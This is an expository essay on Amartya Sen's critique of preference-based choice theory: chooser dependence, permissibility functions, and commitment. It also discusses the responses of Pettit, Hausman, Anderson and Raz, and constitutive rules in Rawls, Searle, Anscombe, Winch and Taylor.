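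Chooser dependence is common where people hold positions of trust. Suppose a woman sits on a hiring committee and her brother is the best candidate. She would be very pleased if her colleagues appointed him, and she might believe that they should, but she leaves the room when they vote. An observer who knew only which appointment she preferred would not understand why she did nothing to bring it about.

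Such cases are difficult to represent with a choice function. When the host assigns the comfortable chair, the guest makes no choice, so her choice function does not record her pleasure. An observer might learn of it indirectly, for example if the guest prefers parties where the host assigns seats. He could also ask her, if he is willing to use evidence other than choices.

Sen gives four possible reasons why the guest leaves the chair. She may want a reputation for being considerate, which could be useful to her later. She may think it morally wrong to grab the best seat when others would like it too. She may expect to feel uncomfortable when people look at her as she heads for it, which would directly affect her welfare. Or she may simply follow the convention for garden parties, without thinking about ethics, her reputation or how she would feel.

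All four motives lead to the same hard chair, as the trustee's possible motives all led to the bonds, and here too an observer could separate some of them by changing the circumstances. If the other guests are strangers she will never see again, her reputation matters less, but she may dislike their disapproving looks just as much. If she arrives first, nobody will see her take the best chair, so a guest who fears only the looks might sit in it, while one who thinks it wrong to take it from others will probably still leave it. Conscience and convention would be harder to distinguish, because many people have learned their moral views from the conventions around them. The observer must also think of the explanations before he can design the comparisons.

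### Permissibility functions

Sen offers a formal model that keeps what the guest would like separate from what she will allow herself to take. A permissibility function K picks out from each menu S the options that the norm allows, written K(S). A preference relation R then compares the options, and M picks those permitted options to which she prefers no other permitted option. Her choice is

C(S) = M(K(S), R).

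In the fruit basket example, the norm changes what the chooser may take but not what she prefers. Her ranking R stays the same all evening, with both apples above taking nothing (x) and apple y slightly ahead of apple z. When y is the only apple, the norm rules out taking it, so K({x, y}) = {x} and she takes nothing. When there are two apples, the norm permits every option, so K({x, y, z}) = {x, y, z} and M gives y, the option she ranks highest.

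M requires only that she prefer no other permitted option to the one she takes. This is weaker than requiring her option to be at least as good as every other, because she may be unable to compare some of them. Sen stresses that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds, which he calls "decisional inescapability". Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it cannot decide which is better, would satisfy M by eating from either. Likewise, a person with two duties she cannot weigh against each other can make an acceptable choice, as long as the norm permits at least one option. If the norm forbade everything she could do, K(S) would be empty and she would have no acceptable choice under the model.

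Two theorems in Sen's paper show how far the norm can be treated as part of her preference. Theorem 6.1 states that for each single menu, some "as if" preference reproduces the choice that K and R produce together. This preference ranks the options she chooses from the menu equal to one another and above all the rest, so someone who maximised it would choose the same options. When there is one apple, for example, the observer can say that the guest chooses as if she preferred nothing to an apple.

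Theorem 6.2 states that in general no one preference can do this for all menus. The fruit basket proves it:

1. Suppose that one preference reproduces both of the guest's choices.
2. From {x, y} she chooses x and not y. M leaves out an option only if she strictly prefers something else in the menu to it, and the only other thing there is x. So she must strictly prefer x to y.
3. From {x, y, z} she chooses y. M picks y only if she strictly prefers nothing in the menu to it, and x is in the menu. So she must not strictly prefer x to y.
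4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so there is no such preference.

The proof does not assume that her preference is complete or transitive, so relaxing those conditions will not help. It does assume that y is the same option in both menus, and redescribing the options drops that assumption. It also uses the same R for every menu. Giving each menu its own "as if" preference avoids the theorem's result, but then the observer could not infer her choice at one basket from her choice at another.

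Theorem 6.1 is also easy to misread as a claim about what the guest feels. It is correct to say that she chooses as if she preferred having nothing to taking the last apple, even if she regrets leaving it. The same description fits a guest to whom good manners have become second nature. For her, the last apple may have lost all its appeal, and the "as if" preference may be close to what she feels.

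A weakness of permissibility functions is that they can reproduce any choices at all if the observer may choose K freely. He can let K(S) contain exactly what the person chose from S and suppose that she is indifferent among all the options. All 24 of the café customer's possible choice functions would then fit, including the 18 that contraction consistency rules out. The observer therefore has to specify the norm in advance, as in the painter's case.

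Suppose he does so for the fruit basket, which also gives three options, and suppose the guest has a strict ranking. The norm requires her to take nothing when there is only one apple, whichever it is. If the host insists that she take one of two apples, she takes the one she likes better. When she may take either apple or nothing, she chooses whichever option she likes best. Only four choice functions meet these conditions, two in which her favourite option is an apple and two in which it is taking nothing. An ordinary strict ranking allows six. A model with a definite norm can therefore make sharper predictions than a model without one, even though it permits violations of contraction consistency. Bossert and Suzumura build a more general theory on a similar idea, in which a chosen option need only be at least as good as the other options that the norm permits.

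### Passing the fruit

Norms have further effects when people can anticipate one another's conduct. Sen illustrates this with a fruit-passing game. In a small version of such a game, Ann and Ben have a basket with one mango and one apple, and both prefer mangoes. Ann can take a fruit and leave the other for Ben, or she can pass him the basket and get the fruit he leaves. The norm is that whoever takes a fruit first should leave the mango.

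If neither of them follows the norm, Ann takes the mango at once, since Ben would take it if she passed him the basket. If Ann follows the norm but thinks that Ben does not, she expects to get the apple whether she takes it herself or passes the basket. She may as well take the apple, and Ben gets the mango. If she knows that Ben also follows the norm, she does better by passing him the basket, because he takes the apple and she gets the mango without taking it herself. Ann's tastes and manners are the same in the last two cases, but her knowledge of Ben's manners changes who gets which fruit.

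Ben's choice can also depend on what he knows about Ann. Suppose he may pass the basket back once, and Ann then has to take a fruit. If he thinks she would grab the mango, he gains nothing by passing the basket back, so he takes the apple and she gets the mango. If he knows that she follows the norm, he passes the basket back, she has to take the apple, and he gets the mango. So two people who know each other to be polite can compete to avoid choosing first.

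In one game, Ann grabs the mango. In the other, she passes the basket and Ben leaves the mango for her. An observer who looks only at who eats what will see no difference between the two games. Most people would think Ann greedy in the first. In the second she has broken no rule, though some might feel she took advantage of Ben's good manners.

Baccelli adds a case in which it is polite to take the last apple only after the host has had some fruit. A guest who is offered the choice between one apple and nothing twice in an evening may then take nothing before the host has had fruit and the apple afterwards. Her choices do not define a choice function, because a choice function must give the same answer whenever the menu is the same. Baccelli notes that Sen could use this to press his objection further, since such choices can still be coherent. He also takes it as a reason to ask whether the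 observer has defined the options correctly. To do so, the observer would have to know that it matters whether the host has had fruit, and he cannot learn this from the contents of the basket.

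## Commitment and obligation as reasons distinct from preference

The guest who leaves the last apple is difficult for preference models because of the pattern in her choices. Sen's older argument concerns people's motives, so it applies even to someone whose choices fit a single ranking perfectly, such as the trustee who buys bonds because the money belongs to the child.

Sen gave the argument as a lecture at Oxford in 1976 and published it as *Rational Fools* (1977). He starts from Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that only self-interest moves people. Edgeworth thought this was roughly true in war and trade, though not of people in general. The alternative he considered was utilitarianism, a concern for everyone's happiness, which he thought had little force in war and trade. Sen replies that people also act for their families, friends, local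 communities and social classes, so showing that traders are not utilitarians does not show that they are egoists.

Economists can also make egoism true by definition, by counting whatever a person consistently chooses as her own interest. By this definition, even what Sen calls "a raving altruist" pursues her own interest. Sen regards this as an evasion, and notes that Joseph Butler argued against a similar move in his sermons of the 1720s. A person's choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and her own welfare may be only one of them.

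### Sympathy and commitment

Suppose a woman learns that guards in a foreign prison torture the inmates. If the knowledge makes her sick, Sen calls her concern sympathy, because it directly affects her own welfare. If she feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, he calls her concern commitment.

Sen thinks that acting from sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, since a woman distressed by torture may relieve her own distress by helping to stop it. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that relief need not be her aim. She may want the torture to stop and feel better as a side effect, or she may want to feel better and see stopping the torture as a way to do so. She would have a reason to take a pill that made her forget the prison only if relief were her aim. A sympathetic woman who wants the torture to stop would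 refuse the pill, and so would a committed one, so this choice would not distinguish them. Peacock concludes that commitment differs from sympathy in the reason that moves a person, not in the welfare she expects to gain.

Expected welfare can be useful evidence about a person's motives. Suppose a woman would need an evening to write a letter of protest. News of a prisoner's release would be worth as much to her as twenty free evenings, but she thinks her letter would raise the chance of release by only one in a hundred. Her expected gain is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 of an evening, less than the evening she would give up. If she writes the letter anyway, the hope of feeling relieved cannot be her only motive, though she might also enjoy having tried to help.

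In one of Sen's definitions, a person acts from commitment when she chooses an act that she believes will be worse for her own welfare than another available act. This would leave out someone who keeps a promise on principle when keeping it is also best for her. Sen therefore extends the definition to cover a person who would have made the same choice in at least one situation where it was no longer best for her. An observer could in principle check this by changing the circumstances, but only with a measure of her welfare other than her choices. An observer who defined her welfare by what she chose would never find a case of commitment.

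Sen illustrates the distinction with two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A tells Boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. A complains that this is unfair. B asks which apple A would have taken, and A says the small one, of course. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one.

Sen grants that B wins this round of the argument. But if A would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing B get the large one, he would have lost nothing when B took it. A's anger suggests that he would have chosen the small apple out of commitment, perhaps because he thinks whoever chooses should leave the better one.

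Peacock reports in a later discussion of the story that Geoffrey Brennan doubted it illustrates commitment. A's anger can also be explained another way. Like Ann passing the basket to Ben, A may have let B choose because he expected B to be polite and leave him the large apple. His anger makes sympathy an unlikely motive, but he could have acted on principle or could be angry because his plan failed.

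If A does have principles, his complaint is coherent. Peacock connects commitment with agent-relative reasons, which refer to the person who has them. A's rule forbids each boy to take the larger apple when he is the one choosing, but it doesn't require anyone to make sure that A gets the small one. Although A gets the small apple either way, B broke the rule that A would have followed.

### Ranking rankings

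The fool in Sen's title is a person for whom economists use a single ranking to represent his interests, welfare, view of what he should do, and actual choices. Sen argues that such a person would be "close to being a social moron" because he could not tell these things apart.

Sen proposes that a person can also rank rankings, and calls the result a meta-ranking. A smoker who wishes he did not enjoy cigarettes so much ranks smoking above not smoking, but he would rather have the opposite ranking. A meta-ranking could place some of the café customer's six possible rankings above others, for instance because the coffee growers treat their workers badly.

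Suppose two neighbours, Carla and Dev, share a muddy track. Each can spend £10 on gravel, and every £10 of gravel is worth £7 to each of them. If both pay, each gets £14 of benefit for £10 and is £4 better off. If only Carla pays, she is £3 worse off and Dev is £7 better off. If neither pays, nothing changes. Whatever the other does, each neighbour is £3 better off not paying than paying. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma.

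If Carla cares only about her own gain, she ranks the outcomes from best to worst as follows: Dev alone pays, both pay, neither pays, she alone pays. She might instead rank both paying first and keep the rest of the order. She would then pay if she expected Dev to pay, but not otherwise. Or she might prefer to pay whether or not Dev did. Cudd explains in *Commitment as Motivation* that Sen used these three kinds of ranking in an earlier paper to show how cooperation could be rational. If both neighbours act as if they had the second ranking, and trust each other to do so, both will pay.

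A moral meta-ranking might put the unconditional ranking first and the purely selfish one last. But as Cudd notes, Sen offered meta-rankings as a structure rather than a theory, so people with different moralities can use them to express different views. A meta-ranking also does not determine which ranking a person acts on, so the smoker may sincerely wish he had other tastes and still light a cigarette.

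### From welfare to goals

In *Rational Fools*, commitment separates a person's choices from her own welfare. Sen went further in the 1980s. Cudd sets out three assumptions that he distinguished within the economists' idea of self-interest:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: she chooses whatever best serves her own goals, irrespective of other people's goals.

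The woman who feels sick when she hears about the prison violates the assumption of self-centred welfare. If she writes her letter from commitment, she also has a goal other than her own welfare. But stopping the torture may well be her own goal, and then she still satisfies the assumption of self-goal choice. Sen claims, more radically, that people sometimes violate that assumption too.

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two forms of commitment that Sen's account might include. In goal-modifying commitment, a person changes her own goals because she recognises what other people want and how her behaviour affects them. In goal-displacing commitment, the goals of another person or a group, or possibly a moral norm, replace her own goals in determining what she does. Pettit accepts the first form but thinks the second makes no sense.

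1. When a person acts intentionally, she is trying to achieve something.
2. Whatever she is trying to achieve is, for that reason, one of her goals.
3. So every intentional act serves some goal of the person who performs it.

The trustee may look like a counterexample because, although she might enjoy gambling on shares, she sets this aside and asks only what would be best for the child. On Pettit's view, she has adopted the goal of serving the child, and that goal guides her when she compares the bonds with the shares. Otherwise, it would be hard to see why she studies the interest rates. According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Pettit distinguishes "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires, which helps explain why people might think she has no such goal. Roughly, a person feels a phenomenal desire, as she feels a craving, but she can have a non-phenomenal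 one without any such feeling. The trustee may feel no urge to buy bonds and still want to buy them in the non-phenomenal sense.

Sen defended his position in his keynote at the 2004 workshop for which Pettit wrote his paper. *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (Sen 2005) argues that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include unselfish ones. People who live in a society have reasons to consider one another's goals, and recognising those goals can be part of thinking rationally.

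In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes an airline passenger enjoying the sun through his window. The man beside him asks him to lower the shade so that he can see his computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a silly waste of time, but he lowers the shade. He accepts that others may pursue their own aims and limits the pursuit of his own accordingly, without adopting the goal of helping people play silly games.

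Pettit could answer that the passenger's goal is to be considerate, but this would have to be an unusual kind of goal. Someone whose goal is a clean beach will leave one piece of litter to pick up two others. If the trustee's goal were that trustees serve their beneficiaries, she might similarly neglect the child's fund for a month to stop two other trustees from stealing. Most conscientious trustees would not do this, because their duty is to look after the fund in their own charge. Pettit's premises do allow for the unusual kind of goal, such as the goal that I should not neglect my own trust now. His objection therefore succeeds if "goal" covers anything a person might try to do, but it does not show that an obligation works like a wish for some result.

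Cudd presents the problem as a dilemma. If a commitment that displaces the agent's goals comes from outside her, her behaviour does not seem to express her agency. If the commitment motivates her from within, it seems to be her own goal after all. Cudd's solution is tacit commitment, in which an internalised norm regulates a person's behaviour without her attending to it. She imagines a student, Anil, who chooses a mango for a dormitory dinner. He may want to impress his girlfriend with authentic Indian food, or he may just be in the habit of cooking the food of his homeland. In the second case he acts from his identity, and Cudd counts this as agency because he is responding to a norm, even though he does not aim to follow it. This seems right about habits, but it does not help with the trustee, who knows what her duty is and thinks about it before she acts.

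### Preference as a ranking of everything that matters

Hausman rejects Sen's view of commitment. He recommends that economists use "preference" to mean an all-things-considered ranking. This ranking reflects everything that matters to a person when she compares her options, including her tastes, welfare and duties. Hausman distinguishes the ranking from the factors that influence it, and he counts commitment as one of those factors.

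When the painter turns down £350 because she has promised to work for £200, Sen can say that she acts against her preference. Hausman would say that her promise leads her to prefer the £200 job. Without the promise, she would have ranked the jobs the other way round. Hausman's ranking is a state of mind that exists before she chooses, so his view is not the behavioural interpretation.

Much of the disagreement among Sen, Pettit and Hausman is verbal. All three could predict that the trustee will buy bonds even though she would enjoy gambling on shares, and that she will stop managing the fund if a court replaces her. Sen would say that she is not pursuing her own goals. Pettit would say that serving the child has become one of her goals, and Hausman would say that, all things considered, she prefers to serve the child. Observing the trustee further would not settle which description is right,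 because the three use "goal" and "preference" in different senses.

Sen writes in *Rational Fools* that none of his criticisms depends on how one defines rationality, because the main issue is whether people pursue their self-interest in every act. They do not, and Pettit and Hausman agree. If economists adopt Hausman's definition of preference, they can no longer assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. So an economist who uses one ranking for both choice and welfare is mistaken, whatever he calls that ranking. Hausman's proposal is a stronger objection to Sen's claim that committed people choose against their preferences, which is true only if "preference" means something narrower than an all-things-considered ranking.

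The definition does not specify whether the trustee ranks the bonds first out of conscience or fear of an audit. Hausman can readily accept this because he separates preferences from their causes. The definition also does not specify whether a person forms her ranking by weighing her duty against everything else, or whether her duty changes what she is willing to weigh.

### Deciding as a member of a group

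Elizabeth Anderson sympathises with Sen, but in *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"* (2001) she argues that he had not explained what makes a committed person's action rational if she is not satisfying her preferences. According to Cudd, Sen replied that Anderson had underestimated how flexible the maximising framework was. Cudd also finds a different idea in a 1986 paper, where Sen describes a rational choice as one that avoids the options a person would reject on reflection. Someone who chooses this way need not be maximising anything.

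Cudd suggests that Sen could answer that it is rational for Carla and Dev to act as if they had different preferences, because doing so better satisfies the preferences they actually have. If both pay for gravel, each is £4 better off than if neither does. But this does not give Carla an individual reason to pay, because if Dev is going to pay, she gains £4 by paying and £7 by keeping her money. She still needs some reason to think about what is better for both of them.

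Anderson argues that the principle it is rational to act on depends on who is deliberating. If Carla thinks of herself as a separate individual, she asks, "What should I do, given what Dev may do?", and her best choice is to keep her money. If she identifies with the pair, she asks, "What should we do?" The two neighbours together gain £8 if both pay, £4 if one pays and nothing if neither pays, so both should pay. Carla's part is to buy £10 worth of gravel. On Anderson's account, a person acts from commitment when she sees herself as a member of a group and acts on a principle that it is rational for that group to adopt.

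This helps explain much ordinary conduct. People who vote or save water in a drought often say that everyone has to do their share, although they know that their own share makes almost no difference. It also suggests a way to defend Sen's claim about goals. Peter and Schmid report that Hans Bernhard Schmid thinks the claim "makes perfect sense with regard to collective goals", since the goal Carla acts on belongs to her and Dev together. Pettit might reply that a goal she shares is still partly hers. Cudd, too, sees nothing mysterious in acting on a collective goal that one regards as at least partly one's own.

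A harder problem for Anderson is that people belong to many groups. The surgeon who knows about a colleague's error belongs to the hospital staff, who may all be better off if they keep quiet. She also belongs to the medical profession, and is a citizen who may need an operation one day. If she asks "What should we do?" as one of the staff, she could decide to conceal the error. Cudd notes that Sen did not assume that all commitment is good, and that group loyalty often mixes selfish and selfless conduct. Anderson's account explains how an identity can make a principle rational, but the surgeon also needs to know which identity should count.

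Dev may not see himself and Carla as a pair. The pair would still do best if both paid, but if Carla pays and Dev keeps his money, she loses £3. So besides identifying with a group, she may need some assurance that the other members will do their part.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

Joseph Raz gives a different account of how duties affect decisions in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). He describes a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend urges the soldier to disobey and gives good reasons. Without disputing these reasons, the soldier says that it is not for him to decide on the merits of the order, because being under someone's orders means obeying even when the orders are mistaken.

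Raz calls the soldier's reason exclusionary, meaning that it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. An ordinary reason counts for or against doing something, as the tradesman's loss counts against taking the van. For Raz, an order has both roles. It gives the soldier an ordinary reason to take the van and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against taking it. Sen's permissibility function differs because it rules out options rather than reasons.

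Suppose the order gives the soldier an ordinary reason of strength 2 to take the van, and the tradesman's loss is a reason of strength 5 against taking it. If he weighed the two, he would refuse. But if the order also excludes the loss from his decision, he obeys even though the loss is the stronger reason. An observer might instead explain his obedience by supposing that the order is a reason of strength 6, which outweighs the loss. Joseph Heath's model treats norms as weights of this general kind, adding the value of complying with a norm to the value of the expected outcome.

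The observer can tell the two accounts apart only by changing the reasons against obeying. Suppose the order excludes reasons about property but not reasons about people's safety.

| Reason against obeying | Order as a weight of 6 | Order as a weight of 2 that excludes reasons of property |
|---|---|---|
| Tradesman's loss, strength 5 | Obeys | Obeys |
| Tradesman's loss, strength 8 | Refuses | Obeys |
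| Risk to a passer-by, strength 3 | Obeys | Refuses |

The soldier under an exclusionary order ignores a strong reason but acts on a weaker one. No fixed weight for the order can reproduce this, because the weight would have to be more than 5 to explain why he obeys when the loss has strength 5, and less than 3 to explain why he refuses when the risk has strength 3.

The observer needs an independent measure of how strong each reason is. He might look at what the soldier does off duty. If the soldier would need at least £500 to cause the loss but only £300 to run the risk, the loss is the stronger reason. This assumes that each reason is as strong on duty as off, which seems plausible but is hard to check.

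A defender of weights can still reproduce every choice in the table by letting the order's weight depend on what opposes it, such as 100 against reasons of property and 2 against reasons of safety. The two accounts would then differ only if a loss of property had a strength above 100. Even then they might agree, because Raz's account allows exclusions to have limits, and an order to take a van may not exclude the ruin of a whole town. A sufficiently detailed ranking of the soldier's options would also fit all of these choices, because they are consistent with each other.

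The choices also look the same whenever the order and the merits agree. A soldier who thinks taking the van is a good idea will take it whether or not he regards the order as excluding other reasons. His reasoning can differ, though, because he may obey without considering the tradesman at all, or he may obey because he has decided that the tradesman's loss is small.

Excluding a reason is different from being indifferent to it. If the officer withdraws the order, Raz's soldier will return the van, because the tradesman's loss again counts at full strength. A soldier who had stopped caring about the tradesman might keep it. A soldier who treated the order as a weight of 6 would also return it, so this test identifies the indifferent soldier but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

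Besides orders, Raz discusses a woman who is offered an investment after a long day and has to answer by midnight. She hasn't judged it to be a bad investment, but she turns it down because she has a rule against making such decisions when she is too tired to trust her judgement. Her tiredness is no evidence that the investment will fail, so it would be odd to weigh it as a reason against investing. A decision theorist might answer that she should give less weight to her estimate of the profits when she is tired, and that her refusal follows from ordinary weighing. That may be a good way to decide, but it requires her to make an estimate and correct it, which she doesn't have to do if she follows her rule.

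### Reasons that do not depend on desire

Raz's soldier can say that he has a reason to obey whether he wants to or not. John Searle makes such reasons central to his account of rationality. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), he imagines ordering and drinking a beer in a bar. When the bill arrives, it would be absurd for him to say that he has examined his desires and found no wish to pay. By ordering the beer, he gave himself a reason to pay that does not depend on what he wants later, which Searle calls a desire-independent reason. He thinks people create such reasons all the time, most obviously by promising, which is possible only because of what he calls constitutive rules.

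Followers of David Hume reply that a belief alone cannot move anyone to act. The customer may believe that he owes the money, but he will pay only if he also has a desire, such as to honour his debts or avoid a scene. A second customer with the same belief but no such desire will leave without paying, so on this view the two men must differ in what they want.

Searle can agree that the first customer wants to pay. In his view, the man wants to pay because he recognises that he owes the money, so the desire results from the reason, not the reverse. Thomas Nagel had argued similarly in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Anyone who acts intentionally wants to act in some sense, but this may mean only that certain considerations moved him. The same applies to Pettit's argument. Even if the trustee has the goal of serving the child, she may have it only because she recognises a duty to do so.

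The Humean will ask why recognising the debt produces a desire to pay in one customer and not in the other. He suspects that the first man already had a general wish to pay what he owes before he entered the bar. Searle can say that the second man is weak-willed or irrational. Both accounts are compatible with one man paying and the other walking out, so the customers' choices will not show which account is right.

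Imagining that a desire disappears is more informative. If a pill removed the customer's thirst before he ordered, he would no longer have the same reason to order a beer. But if a pill removed his desire to pay after he had drunk the beer, most people would think he still owed the money, and he would probably say so himself if asked before taking it. A Humean can explain this by saying that the customer now wants to pay his debts even if he later stops wanting to. He could have such a desire, but it differs from thirst in just the way Searle would expect of an obligation.

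The Humean theory is also more about what moves the customer than about what he owes. Even if it is right that he will not pay without some desire to, the bar owner can still demand the money from a customer who has no such desire.

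## Actions that exist only under social rules

A customer who drinks a beer in a bar owes money for it only because he drank it in a place where people buy and sell. A visitor who had never come across buying and selling could watch the barman put a slip of paper on the counter and not know that anybody owed anything. The visitor could not ask whether the customer prefers paying to leaving without paying, because he would not know that paying was an option.

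An observer has to identify a person's options before ranking them. For options such as keeping a promise, voting or paying a fine, the observer can do this only by referring to social rules. Several philosophers have argued from such cases that norms are needed before any ranking is possible. Sen's dinner guest is different. Taking the last apple is rude only because of a rule, but an observer can see that she took it without knowing the rule.

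### Practices and the acts they define

John Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, uses the word "practice" for any activity structured by a system of rules, such as a game, a trial or a parliament. Anyone can throw a ball, run, or swing a piece of wood, but only someone playing baseball can steal a base or strike out. If baseball did not exist, a person who made the same movements would be doing something else.

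Rawls contrasts the rules of a practice with rules of thumb. Suppose someone decides, after a few bad experiences, not to tell dying people what is wrong with them when they ask. We can describe a dying man's question, and the answer he gets, whether or not anyone has this rule. The cases came first and the rule sums them up, so it makes sense to set it aside for a man who would be better off knowing. Rawls argues that promising is different, because nobody could have made a promise until people understood that promises bind. People could not have first found that keeping promises usually worked out well and then made a rule of it. In his terms, the rules of a practice are logically prior to particular cases.

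Rawls makes a logical claim that any given promise presupposes a practice of promising. He accepts that a practice nobody had ever engaged in would not be a practice. Read as history, his claim sounds too abrupt, since promising may have developed gradually as people announced their plans, came to rely on one another's announcements, and began to resent changes of mind.

Rawls wanted to defend utilitarianism, which judges conduct by its consequences, against the objection that a utilitarian would break a promise whenever doing so would do slightly more good. He answers that good consequences justify having the practice of promising, but that the practice does not let people break their promises merely because doing so would be best on the whole. The painter can defend breaking her promise by saying that her neighbour lied to her about the job, or that keeping her word would have been disastrous.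 If she says only that taking the £350 was best on the whole, Rawls thinks people would wonder whether she knows what "I promise" means. She would be like a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion.

This limits what the painter can offer as a defence, but not what she can do or want. She may fully understand promising and still break her promise. An observer can therefore rank keeping the promise against breaking it, although the painter could do neither without the practice of promising.

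Rawls treats punishment in the same way. Roughly, a person suffers punishment when the legal authorities take away some of his normal rights because he has broken a law. A trial must have established that he broke it, and the law must already have specified the penalty. A gang that locks a man in a cellar may confine him just as a prison would, but it does not punish him in this sense. Rawls also coins the word "telishment" for an institution in which officials may frame an innocent man when they think a conviction would benefit society. To an observer outside the prison, a telished man would look just like a punished one. Rawls doubts that such an institution could be useful, partly because citizens would not know whether to feel sorry for convicts.

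### Searle's formula

*Constitutive rules, language, ontology* traces John Searle's account of social institutions to Rawls and Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Constitutive Rules*, Searle distinguishes regulative rules, which govern behaviour that could exist without them, from constitutive rules, which make new kinds of behaviour possible. The rule about the last apple is regulative, whereas the rules of chess are constitutive, because without them people could push pieces of wood around a board but could not give checkmate.

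In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle writes constitutive rules in the form "X counts as Y in context C". Saying "I'll do it on Saturday" (X) counts as a promise (Y) in a serious conversation between neighbours (C), though not in the rehearsal of a play. The formula can also apply to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as promising, some promises count as contracts, and making a certain kind of contract counts as marrying. Each new status brings rights and duties, which Searle thinks give people reasons to act that don't depend on their desires.

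Money is his favourite example. A €20 note can buy things only because people accept it as money, and most money is just a record in a bank's computer. Economists' standard data therefore consist of institutional facts. When a shopper spends £12 on bread and cheese, the £12, the prices and the purchase all depend on what people accept as money and as a sale. If she took the same food without paying, an economist would presumably not record a purchase at a price of zero.

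Searle came to accept that some statuses arise without a constitutive rule. For example, a group may treat Sally as its boss by waiting for her before making decisions, even though no rule gave her that status. Searle suggests that institutions may begin this way, which would also fit the idea that promising developed gradually.

Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala have argued that constitutive rules can be reduced to regulative ones. Suppose one rule makes saying certain words count as promising, and another requires people who have promised to do what they said. The two can be combined into a single rule that requires anyone who says the words to do what he said, without mentioning promises. Searle (2015) replies in *Status functions and institutional facts* that the reduction is mistaken. Even if the reduction works, it would not let an observer describe the action in terms of movements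 alone. He would still need to know the rule about what people must do to understand why the painter turned up on Saturday.

### From potatoes to a debt

In *On Brute Facts*, Anscombe (1958) imagines ordering potatoes from her grocer, who delivers them and sends a bill. She owes him money, and the debt does not consist in any further fact. But these facts amount to a debt only in the context of certain institutions. Even where those institutions exist, the same events might be part of an amateur film. She says the words, the grocer brings the potatoes and the bill, and perhaps she eats the potatoes because he doesn't want them back. She owes him nothing, because they were only acting.

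Anscombe calls a fact "brute" only relative to some other description. The fact that the grocer left potatoes at her house is brute relative to the description "he supplied her with potatoes." The fact that he supplied them is brute relative to "she owes him money," and the fact that she owes him money is brute relative to "she is solvent." So an observer who asks for "just the facts" has to say which description he wants the facts for.

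Anscombe argues that no list of conditions could fully settle when leaving potatoes for a customer counts as supplying them, since we can always imagine a further circumstance that changes the answer again. For example, a grocer who leaves potatoes for a customer has not supplied her with any if he has arranged for a stranger to take them away soon afterwards. This rarely causes trouble in practice, because nobody needs to check whether a delivery is being staged for a film without some reason to suspect it. An economist who counted every delivery followed by a bill as a sale would be right nearly all the time, but he would still need to understand selling to recognise the exceptions.

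### One payment under four descriptions

Suppose a skipper hands £200 in cash to the harbourmaster, who inspects the boats' catches and collects fines for the local court. She is also an old friend who has lent him money before.

| The payment is | What makes it so | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A gift | He owes her nothing, asks for nothing in return and means her to have the money | She may keep it, and he cannot demand it back |
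| A repayment | She lent him £200, and he is settling that loan | She can no longer ask him for the money |
| A bribe | He is paying her to overlook an illegal catch | She has no right to keep the money or to do what he paid for |
| A fine | The court found that he broke a harbour rule with this penalty, and she collects the money for it | He has discharged the penalty, and the money is not hers |

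The banknotes and the hand movements are the same in all four cases, so an observer could not tell them apart even from a perfect film of the quay. The observer would also need to know what position she holds, what the two of them understood the money to be for, and what happened earlier, such as a loan or a conviction.

Keeping the money would also have been a different act in each case. The skipper would have failed to give a present, put off repaying a friend, refrained from bribing an official, or disobeyed a court. The observer misunderstands both options if he records that the skipper preferred having £200 less to having £200 more. He will also have trouble predicting what the skipper does next month. If the skipper was repaying a loan, he has no reason to pay again, but if he was bribing an inspector, he may well do so the next time he lands an illegal catch.

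The two people on the quay may disagree about what happened, and one of them may be lying. The money is not a gift just because the skipper calls it one. Anscombe likewise denies that intention, thought of as "purely interior", makes the difference. An investigator would ask whether the skipper gives such presents to friends who hold no office, and whether the harbourmaster inspects the skipper's boat as often as the others.

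A skipper may also honestly believe he is paying a fine when he is handing the money to an impostor in a harbourmaster's jacket. An observer who wants to predict the skipper's choices should describe this option as paying the fine, just as the observer would describe a guest who unknowingly drinks poisoned wine as choosing wine. But the skipper has not paid the fine, and the court can still demand it.

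### Knowing what one is doing

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Peter Winch argued that people need some grasp of a practice to take part in it. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's Double-Edged Idea*, quotes Winch's example of a man who votes in a parliamentary election. To vote, the man has to live in a society with a parliament and a government that are related in a certain way. He also has to be familiar with these institutions and aware of how his vote is connected with the government that takes power afterwards.

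Suppose a man marks a cross on a ballot paper because a prankster has told him it is a raffle ticket. On Winch's view he has not voted, although the officials will count his paper and it might decide the election. It seems best to say that his paper is a valid vote when determining the result, but that "he voted for the Liberals" does not explain what he did. An observer would be wrong to infer his political preferences from his ballot. Pettit finds Winch's claims about individuals persuasive, but thinks that only some of his claims about society are sound and that none is well established.

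Charles Taylor, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, applies a similar argument to a society's whole vocabulary. People can vote only if they can distinguish a real choice from a forced one. If soldiers guided every citizen's hand, counting the papers would not produce an election. People can negotiate only if they see themselves as separate parties who are free to agree or walk away. Taylor cites a report that life in the traditional Japanese village rested on consensus, which would have broken down if two parties had openly pursued opposed aims. The villagers discussed and adjusted their differences, but an observer who recorded that one family "made an offer" and another "broke off negotiations" would be describing acts that did not exist there.

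Taylor argues that villagers without the idea of bargaining don't bargain under another name, because the practice and the language people use in it depend on each other. He contrasts them with a society that lacks Newton's mechanics, whose members live under the same heavens as everyone else and only understand them differently. He also argues that social scientists cannot recover the shared meanings behind a practice by asking each person about his beliefs and adding up the answers. Two negotiators have their own aims, but they could not begin without a shared idea of what negotiating is.

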